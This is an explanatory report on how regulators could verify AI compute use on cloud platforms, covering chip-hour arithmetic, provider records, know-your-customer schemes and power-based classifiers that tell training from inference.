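# Verifying how computing power is used on cloud platforms, and what operational data a regulator needs

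## What does it mean to verify how computing power is used?

Verifying the use of computing power, or "compute", means establishing what work a set of AI chips did, how much of it, and for whom, from evidence other than the user's own word. This became a practical question when governments wrote rules that apply to AI models built with more than a set amount of compute. Nobody can calculate that amount precisely from the finished model, so someone has to measure it or trust the developer's figure, and regulators have mostly trusted the developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical means of checking the reported figures in any of them.

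In this report, the verifier is the party that checks a claim. It may be a regulator, an inspector or another state. The operator is whoever controls the hardware.

### Who controls the chips

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and developers measure the computation needed to build a model by the total number of these operations. Nvidia's H100 is the chip usually used for comparison. Since one chip would take lifetimes to build a large model, operators connect thousands of them with fast network links into a cluster, housed in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's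 research service. By July 2024, xAI had 100,000 at a single site.

A company that wants such a cluster can rent one from a cloud provider. The provider owns the building, the chips and the network, and the customer logs in remotely and loads its own code and data. The provider can cut the customer off at any time and records how many chips the customer had and for how long, but it does not normally look at the code or data. Under colocation, the customer brings its own machines and rents only floor space, electricity, cooling and a network connection. The landlord can meter the power and log who enters the building, but it has no record of how many chips were used or for how long, and it cannot access the machines. Finally, an AI company can build its own data centre, where it owns the chips, runs them and decides what they do. The only outsiders with relevant records are its suppliers,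 such as the electricity company and the chip vendor.

This matters because the company that owns AI chips is not always the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while the AI laboratories of Google and Meta mostly use their parent companies' hardware. Google therefore rents chips to a rival and also supplies its own laboratory. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

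*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as governments use banks to combat money laundering. The proposal fits best where the provider and the developer are separate firms with separate interests. The paper recommends applying the same duties to providers' internal use, so that a technology company cannot avoid them by using its own cloud, but that company would then be keeping records on itself.

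### Training, inference and the thresholds

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters. During training, chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next fragment of a word (a token), and work backwards to adjust every parameter a little. The forward step costs roughly two operations per parameter for each token and the backward step roughly four. Hence the standard estimate for large models of the common type:

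C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters in use and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues set that beside a more detailed calculation, which came to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. It needs only the forward step, but it continues for as long as people use the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computation in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments rather than the big training run.

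The rules single out training because the amount of computation it uses helps identify models that deserve a regulator's attention. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it was the best available marker, since it correlates with what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, that an outsider can in principle check it without seeing the model's design, and that the cost of crossing a high threshold keeps small firms out of scope. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

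### From operations to chip-hours

Bills and usage logs record chips and hours, so a verifier has to translate a threshold in FLOP into those terms. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives the formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve.

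For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, H is 989 trillion FLOP per second, or close to 10^15. No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues put the usual range of U at 20% to 60%. At 40%, one chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 289 days, and one of 100,000 chips would need 29 days. The EU threshold is a tenth as high, so 10,000 chips reach it in 29 days.

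| Average utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Days on 10,000 H100s | Days on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 139 million | 579 | 58 |
| 40% | 69 million | 289 | 29 |
| 60% | 46 million | 193 | 19 |

By the same arithmetic, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 would have taken about 67 days, within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical.

The calculation assumes that every chip works on the one job throughout, that none fail, and that the cluster stays the same size. It also assumes 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, an H100's peak speed roughly doubles, so the same job takes about half the chip-hours at the same utilisation. Since the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, a verifier who knows the chip-hours but not the number format can misjudge the operation count by a factor of two, even if everyone reports honestly.

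A larger difficulty is that the total is only a proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computation, so a model below a fixed threshold may match an older one above it. They also use more computation after the main training run, for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model in this later stage. The EU's count includes such work, but it may happen months later and on another provider's chips, so it will not show up in the hours of the first run. A finished model can also do better on a hard question if it computes for longer before answering. This computation is part of inference, which the training threshold does not count.

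There is also disagreement about which computation counts toward a model's training total. Many developers train models on text generated by other models. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would prefer to exclude general-purpose synthetic data, because a developer can reuse it for many models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. The Commission's approach seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but it makes verification harder because some of what looks like inference to the provider is legally part of training.

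### Five claims that may need checking

Suppose a company declares that it trained one model on 8,000 rented H100s for 29 days at 40% utilisation, and so used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. That declaration contains several claims that need different evidence.

Verifying how computing power is used includes identifying the customer. The provider has a name, a payment method and login addresses, though Heim and colleagues caution that customers can falsify much of this. It is harder to find out who ultimately controls the firm behind the account.

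The verifier must also check the amount of computation. The bill confirms 8,000 chips for 29 days, and a customer can hardly alter it, but it gives only an upper limit on the computation performed. At full utilisation those chips could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and even at a realistic 60% they would have crossed it. The verifier therefore needs utilisation logs, or the model's size and amount of training data for the 6 × P × D estimate. According to Erben and colleagues, the two kinds of estimate can differ by up to a factor of two, which makes it hard to attribute a mismatch to fraud. Comparing them would not be enough to establish whether a declaration this close to the threshold is accurate.

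The same number of chip-hours could go to training an AI model, serving a chatbot or running a climate simulation, so the type of work has to be verified separately. Heim and colleagues call sorting jobs into such categories workload classification, and they expect that providers can do it from readings such as power draw and network traffic, without opening the customer's files.

A verifier may also want to know whether a job ran with the declared model, data and safety tests. Outside readings can't show this, because it depends on the code and data themselves.

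The last claim is that nothing else ran. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration can prove that it lacks one. It helps that chips are physical and finite, because the more of a known stock the verifier can match to permitted work, the less remains for anything hidden. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer or job used. Here it has the wider meaning of matching all declared work against the chips' total capacity.

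For a large fleet, the matching would have to be almost complete. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. On the assumptions above, a fleet of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours, which is less than half a percent of a year. To rule out one hidden run of that size over twelve months, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.5% of the fleet's chip-hours, including idle time. The required share is lower for smaller fleets. Accounting for one fleet also doesn't show what ran on other chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at about 16 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. That total would not include chips that a state had made in secret.

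### Whom the verifier has to trust

The evidence needed for each claim depends on who might be lying. The easiest case is an honest cloud provider monitoring its customers. The provider's records are then good evidence, and the risk is that a customer hides behind a shell company, disguises the work (which probably slows it down) or splits it among several providers. Banks see similar splitting when clients break one large payment into many small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

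Logs are weaker evidence when the operator supplying them may itself mislead the regulator, for instance when it is an AI company with its own data centre or a provider with a large stake in the customer's success. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing a developer's hardware-based compute figure with its parameter-based one, but they concede that this would not expose fraudulent reporting, since a developer could falsify both figures so that they agree. To verify use directly, the regulator or a third party trusted by both sides would need access to the hardware.

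Verification is even harder between rival states, because a government can instruct every firm on its territory, build undeclared sites and tamper with equipment before an inspector arrives. Harack and colleagues plan for states that will cheat whenever they expect to get away with it. Inspection also puts honest states at risk, because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus. Perfect assurance is probably impossible between rival states. Ansari argues that hardware need only make tampering evident afterwards, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than impossible.

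A good result at one of these levels does not carry over to the next. A classifier that correctly sorts the jobs of cooperative customers has not been tested against a customer who is trying to fool it, let alone against a state that controls the meter.

### Operational data and how a regulator gets it

Most of the evidence so far is operational data, the records produced by running a platform, such as customer accounts, chip-hours, network traffic, power draw, and incident logs. Providers already keep these records for billing and finding faults. A regulator can obtain them in three ways.

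With periodic reports, the operator sends a set list of facts on a schedule or after a specified event, such as the start of a large training run. With answers on request, the operator keeps the records and hands them over when the regulator asks. Heim and colleagues favour answers on request for many purposes, with proactive reporting for cases such as very large training runs. Answering on request exposes less customer information, but the regulator must know whom to ask and about what, and the records must still exist. A live feed gives the regulator the data within seconds or minutes of the event. Heim and colleagues note that providers could run several of their checks in real time, but a provider can monitor its own machines without giving the regulator standing access to the data.

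The chip-hour figures give a rough idea of how these options differ in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP would span nine monthly reports on 10,000 H100s. On 100,000, it could start and finish between two reports, and on 1.7 million it could finish over a weekend.

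## What can a cloud provider already see of its customers' work?

A verifier could start from the records that cloud providers already keep for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues listed these records for their 2024 proposal, using six interviews with commercial providers and the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Lambda Labs.

### Billing, scheduling and security records

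The provider's file on each customer holds names, email addresses, bank or card details and tax identifiers, and sometimes government identity documents. Security logs add the time, internet address and device of each login. The provider probably knows much more about large customers. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) noted that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster for that customer.

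The billing system records chip-hours and the type of chip. It measures on-demand rentals in units from seconds to hours, and reserved ones in days to months. The provider can usually assign an AI chip's hours to one account, because customers rarely share one.

Because the provider wired the cluster, it also knows which machines can exchange data fast enough to take part in the same training run. It measures traffic between machines and into and out of the cluster. Heim and Egan expected large training runs to keep most of their traffic inside one cluster, whereas a chatbot service sends answers to many outside addresses around the clock, though fewer at night. A provider could use this difference to help tell the two apart, but the difference alone doesn't establish how accurately it could do so.

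Power readings are a rougher guide. A working chip draws far more electricity than an idle one, but the draw is not proportional to the number of operations, so the provider has to calibrate the reading for each type of chip. Counters inside the chip are more precise. They measure how busy its processing cores are and how fast data moves through its memory. Some providers collect these figures to find faults and improve performance.

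Ansari rates metadata and billing records as "currently deployable" for monitoring, the highest of four feasibility grades. That seems right insofar as the records already exist. But no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so a regulator would have to examine those systems before relying on the totals.

### Code, training data and model weights

A provider's terms usually let its staff open a customer's code, training data or model weights (parameters) only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads but have the technical means to do so. Customers in an ordinary rental therefore rely mainly on the provider's promise to keep their work private.

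What a provider can see depends on the type of rental. Most cloud customers get a virtual machine, where the provider runs its own software, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's operating system. With bare-metal rental, the provider hands over the whole machine and the customer is responsible for all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and can count chips and hours, but it loses the privileged access to the machine that a hypervisor gives. Under colocation, the customer brings its own hardware, and the provider can't even count the chips.

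Confidential computing, or encrypted computing, means customers no longer rely only on a provider's promise not to look at their work. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the provider's software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. This protection hides the code and data, but not the customer's name, the number of chips rented or the electricity they use.

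| Type of rental | Identity and payment | Chips and hours | Power and network | Chip utilisation | Code, data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Technically possible, but against normal terms |
| Bare metal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer's software passes it on | No routine access |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the set-up | No, if the protection holds |
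| Colocation | Yes | No | Total power and outside connection | No | No |

Encryption therefore hides less from a verifier than one might expect, at least on questions about quantity, but colocation hides much more. Tan reports a forecast that the colocation market in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies already rent many chips, will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

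### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers use their position in four ways: as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A securer protects models and data from theft. It relies on door controls, camera footage, access rights and firewalls, and needs to know little about what the customer is computing. Heim and colleagues judged that normal industry practice would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

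Record keeping means storing identity files and usage data in an orderly way, without analysing them. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use these records to trace who had trained or run the model involved. A government could also use anonymous totals to track how demand for computing power is developing.

To verify how customers use computing power, a provider has to actively check what they say. Suppose a customer says it used its chips to train several small models, rather than one large model that it would have had to report. The provider would compare that statement with the chip-hours, network layout, traffic and utilisation, and refer the case to the regulator if the statement did not match the data. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

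As an enforcer, the provider limits or ends a customer's access. It could also withhold a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government of its training run. The provider needs only control of the account and a reason to act, which might come from its own checks or from the police. This enforcement is imprecise because a provider that cannot see the models on its chips cannot switch off just one of them.

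### The know-your-customer scheme

The best-developed part of the idea concerns customers' identity. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for know-your-customer rules for AI computing in 2023. Later that year, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out how such rules might work, drawing on the checks that banks make on their clients.

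The scheme sets a threshold for the number of computing operations a customer uses, initially at about the level used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A provider would multiply each customer's chip-hours by the speed of the chips and keep a running total. If a customer's needs were not known in advance, warnings would go off at set fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%. A customer above the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, a general description of its purpose in using the computing power, and details of anyone it sublet the chips to. The provider would check these against official registers and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as those on a sanctions list or with unclear funding. It would not read customers' code or data at any point.

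Egan and Heim expected few customers to come near the threshold by accident, because most use very little computing power and a handful use enormous amounts. They also use this point to answer complaints about cost. Financial-crime compliance cost institutions in the US and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022, but banks, unlike cloud providers under a threshold, have to check every customer.

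Banking also shows that intermediaries may not follow reporting rules unless regulators enforce them. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A cloud provider with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have at least as much reason to ignore what its customer was doing, so someone would have to check the provider too.

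### An account that reaches the first warning

Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s and says it wants to adapt existing models and run a chatbot. After 90 days it rents another 20,000. The provider applies a threshold of 10^26 operations and assumes 40% utilisation, so the limit is about 69 million chip-hours.

| Event | Day | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Customer adds chips | 90 | 21.6 million chip-hours (31%) |
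| First warning | 109 | 34.7 million (50%) |
| Second warning | 138 | 55.6 million (80%) |
| Threshold | 157 | 69.4 million (100%) |

The chip-hour total in the billing system triggers the first warning. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the customer's bill would have reached about $174 million by then, so the provider would almost certainly have noticed the account already. The warning goes to the provider, which under the scheme doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company unless the customer also fits a high-risk profile.

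Egan and Heim are not quite consistent about when the identity checks start. In their main text, the provider checks the customer's identity before the customer reaches the threshold, while in their appendix the checks begin at the threshold and access ends if the customer has not completed them. The earlier start is safer. This customer would take 48 days to go from the first warning to the threshold, but one with 100,000 chips would take only about two weeks, which isn't long to trace the owners of an unfamiliar company.

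On day 109 the provider still doesn't know how many operations the chips performed. If utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total is between 2.5 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^25. The provider also doesn't know whether the hours went into one model, several models or the chatbot. Egan and Heim note that, because of trial runs, a developer's total use may be two to four times what goes into the finished model. Even an account that passes 10^26 may therefore not have produced a model above that level.

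The provider can narrow this down without opening any files. One very large training run is possible if the 20,000 new chips have fast links to the first 10,000, but much less likely if they are in scattered data centres. The provider can also ask why the customer is using more computing power than its stated purpose requires. But it cannot see whether the same owner has accounts with other providers.

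### What researchers have added since

The records exist, but there are still few established ways to use them. Ansari argues that the 2023 US executive order at least showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible in practice. That seems generous, since the rules requiring providers to identify foreign customers had still only been proposed in 2024. Both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed know-your-customer rules for the cloud, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, but as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

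Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe "compute provisioning audits" of cloud providers. An auditor would use allocation logs, billing records and usage data to work out how much computing power each large customer received. They rate the method as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive, and would limit it to heavy users in high-risk jurisdictions. They also suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with public records of its business, which might raise questions about, for example, a biology laboratory with unusually high use. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a front company can choose a line of business that explains its use.

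*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stricter version. Providers would tie every usage log to a verified identity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the logs and the system settings behind them. This would give a regulator firmer evidence than a provider's own report, but it would also require much wider access to customer records.

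Other work questions how widely the idea can be applied. The original scheme suits training, where a large, identifiable customer signs up for a long job. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers extending the same duties to inference, where requests are small, very numerous and often sent by software. The provider's customer is then typically the company that runs the chatbot, whose own customers ask the questions. If a capable model's weights are public, users can also run it outside the big clouds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring what users do would be legally or commercially viable at the necessary scale, and cites an objection that know-your-customer duties conflict with privacy rules.

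A high threshold also leaves out customers whom a government may care about for other reasons. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tan considers this enough chips to fine-tune leading models but far too few to train new ones. If each chip matched two and a half H100s, they would take around 500 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. Checks based only on identity could apply to such a customer from the first day, but checks that begin at 10^26 operations would miss it for more than a year.

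### Companies that own their chips

A rental bill is good evidence partly because two companies with opposite interests have accepted it. The customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't receive, and the provider doesn't want to give hours away. When an AI company runs its own data centre, its scheduling software may keep equally detailed logs of which team used which chips, but nobody outside the company has any reason to dispute them.

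Some of the largest users fall into this gap, including the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Heim and colleagues see a similar weakness where provider and developer have close financial ties, as with Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, because both sides profit from rapid progress and could agree on a false report. They suggest rewards or protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections, and rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers. Egan and Heim wanted companies to keep the same records on internal use, but expected the US government would need more legal authority to require this.

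A government can also require the owner to declare the site. The 2023 order required this for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networking. In 16-bit operations, that threshold equals slightly more than 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so the 100,000-chip site that xAI had by July 2024 would have fallen just short. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that AI companies report their large data centres and their large computing jobs on foreign clouds, and notify the government before each leading-edge training run.

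A regulator could learn from declarations of this kind where to look and how much the site could compute at most. A register of chip sales, which Heim and colleagues also discuss, would help the regulator check the number of chips. Neither would show what the chips had been used for, so the regulator would need inspectors, or measurements that the owner cannot alter, to find that out.

### Records that stop at each platform

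Even when a customer uses an independent provider, that provider's records cover only its own platform. A customer can divide its work among several providers, and each may then have an accurate record of a small account while no one sees all of the customer's work.

Adding the accounts together would first require a common way of identifying customers, preferably by their ultimate owners, since the same company may appear under different names. Providers would also have to convert chip-hours into operations the same way. If one assumed 30% utilisation and another 60%, their totals for identical rentals would differ by a factor of two. Dates and rates of use also matter because they help show whether accounts on different platforms could belong to one project. Somebody would have to receive or compare the records, as US regulators do with their consolidated record of share trading.

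In the simplest arrangement, one-way reporting, every provider sends figures to the government and none sees another's. Heim and Egan recommended that providers report every six months the total computing power contracted to each region, which might reveal a sudden rise in medium-sized rentals from one country. They also wanted providers to share information on individual customers approaching the threshold.

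To find large customers they have in common, two providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let them compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. The basic method does not add up a customer's chip-hours, so the providers would have to follow up a match with a further exchange or a report to the regulator. It also depends on both providers having identified the customer correctly, and would miss a customer that used a shell company with a different name at one of them.

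Choosing which customers to put on the lists is harder. If providers list only those near the threshold, they will miss a customer who stays well below it on every platform. A lower cut-off would catch more such customers, but it would also expose more companies that have done nothing reportable. Heim and colleagues point out that only a limited number of providers can supply computing power on the scale that matters, so the pool of providers could at least be small.

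A small pool makes the confidentiality problem worse in one respect, because its members are direct competitors. The size and timing of a rental may reveal that an AI company is about to train a new model, and roughly how large it will be. Some providers develop rival models themselves. Customer lists and contract volumes are also commercially valuable, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging them. They recommend official guidance or, if necessary, protection in legislation. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This precedent is encouraging but only partly comparable. Cloud providers sell chip-hours, so data on them would reveal more about a firm's sales than details of a cyberattack do.

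One-way reporting avoids most of the antitrust problem, but it gives the government a central file on the industry's largest customers. Avellar and Grunewald favour a platform on which providers share selected warning signs, modelled on the platforms financial institutions use against fraud. Either system would cover only the providers that take part. Tan mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gives China's Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. An American system would not include the deal unless that provider joined or the United States made reporting a condition of selling the chips to it.

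## Can measurements show whether chips are training a model?

Workload classification uses readings such as power draw to judge whether chips were training a model or answering users' questions, which a provider's bill does not show. Several research groups tested this in 2026. On single machines, their classifiers sorted about 97% to 98% of recordings correctly. The classifiers did worse against some disguised work, and the groups did not test them on real training clusters.

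### Why training leaves a different trace

Training and inference both require a forward pass through the model. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an optimizer then updates the model's parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running that text through the model. A developer can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

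High energy use alone doesn't prove training, because a busy chatbot server also uses a lot of energy and an outsider doesn't know how much text the chips processed. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 chip, and in 101 of them (35%) the ratio of calculations to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

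The optimizer step is the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, explain that the chip probably spends most of this step waiting for its memory, so its current dips briefly before the next forward pass begins. Inference has no optimizer step. The chip first reads the user's prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of calculation, and then produces the answer token by token (decode), at a rate limited by memory speed.

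In large training runs, thousands of chips also calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% during the exchange, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on protecting the power grid from these swings. *EasyRider* estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while exchanging results. Chatbot servers handle requests that arrive at different times, so they are less likely to pause together.

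### How a classifier learns the difference

Researchers begin with jobs whose type they know. They record the readings, cut each recording into short windows, and calculate features for each window, such as average power, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell. Rahman and Tajdari used 166 features. A learning program then looks for combinations of features that separate training from everything else.

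Both research teams used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window of measurements, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and then classifies the window as training or not. The share of trees that classify it as training estimates the probability that it is. Whoever runs the classifier sets the probability threshold for flagging a window. A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more work that isn't training.

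Both classifiers first separate AI from other computing, then separate training from inference. For the second stage, Rahman and Tajdari left out absolute levels of power and memory so that the result would depend on the pattern over time rather than the size of the chip.

The test has to use recordings the classifier has not seen. Two neighbouring windows from one run are almost identical, so if one were in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier could do well just by recognising the run. Rahman and Tajdari put all windows from a run in either the training data or the test data. Gargiulo and Kulp were stricter in one respect, because they kept every recording of a given AI model out of the training data and used those recordings for testing.

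### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips provide readings of their condition to the software that manages them. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processing cores and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the job, and the readings contain none of the customer's code or data.

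The experiment covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, and 1,404 runs totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, almost half of them disguised as something else, and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 26,496 overlapping 30-second windows. It identified 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training (the false-positive rate). These figures describe individual windows rather than whole runs. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 98.15%, with five-second windows.

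The classifier also worked well on chips that were not in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on ordinary workloads on the ninth, accuracy was between 99.8% and 100%. Training on several GPU models seems to have been essential, because classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from several kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every new chip.

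All these results depend on unaltered readings. That is a reasonable assumption when an honest provider monitors a customer who controls only their own programs. It fits bare-metal rental less well, where the provider receives chip readings only if the customer's software passes them on. An AI company that owns its data centre controls all the software and could send the regulator invented readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job. A better classifier would not help, because its input would be false. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would apply to such an operator only if the chips themselves protected the readings.

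### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this dependence by measuring current from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the cables that supply extra power to an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second, in five-second segments. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work, counting an idle chip as one.

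When tested on AI models that were not in its training data, the classifier correctly labeled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. The macro-averaged F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight, was 0.955, so the classifier also did well on the smaller classes.

The probe doesn't have to take readings especially quickly. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256. Built-in readings and outside probes have different practical weaknesses.

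| | Built-in readings | Probe on the power cable |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Nine kinds of reading | Current only |
| Speed in the experiments | Once a second | About ten million times a second |
| Equipment to add | None, if the software can be trusted | A probe at the machine, with protection against tampering |
| Main weakness | Whoever controls the software can forge the readings | The verifier needs physical access, probably all the time |
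| Hardware tested | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips per machine | One H200 |

Power readings from the chip and from an outside meter can also be checked against each other. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to an ordinary smart plug and compared the power at the wall with the power its GPU reported. During normal work, the two rose and fell together closely. During some disguised runs, the rest of the computer used far more power than usual, which showed up in the plug's readings but not the GPU's. With both measurements in place, someone faking the chip's readings would have to make them match a meter they don't control.

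The 97% may not carry over to other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill, while a real chatbot also does decode. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried their two published classifiers on his own recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguised work flagged every window of ordinary prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Kimpson notes that a verifier could not have predicted from either classifier which of these results to expect.

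### Recognising only the permitted work

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records that work, and a monitor later looks for anything that does not resemble the recordings. The method therefore checks whether the chip is doing the declared work, rather than whether it is training. It suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, but ordinary cloud customers do not have to make such declarations.

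He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 chip. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The monitor uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the recordings at random points. A window that takes only a few divisions to separate from all the others is unusual and gets a high score.

The verifier then has to choose a threshold for what counts as too unusual. Kimpson scored five-second windows from a separate set of declared recordings, made on a different day, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 5% of those windows exceeded it. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows were above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it. A new window began every second, so an alarm could start within a few seconds.

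On the test day, Kimpson inserted short episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, into work declared as inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the others was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated answers for less than half an hour. There were no alarms in that time, but so short a test is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no prefill. The false-alarm rate for a busy chatbot service is therefore still largely unknown.

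### Why the reference recording must be complete and honest

The monitor can only be as good as its record of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. Some recordings in the reference are used to fit the model, and the rest are used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happened when either set was flawed.

When he left idling out of both the model and the threshold recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That makes the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice at once. The more dangerous mistake was to include idling in the threshold recordings but not in the model. Idling then received high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so the machine appeared to be compliant.

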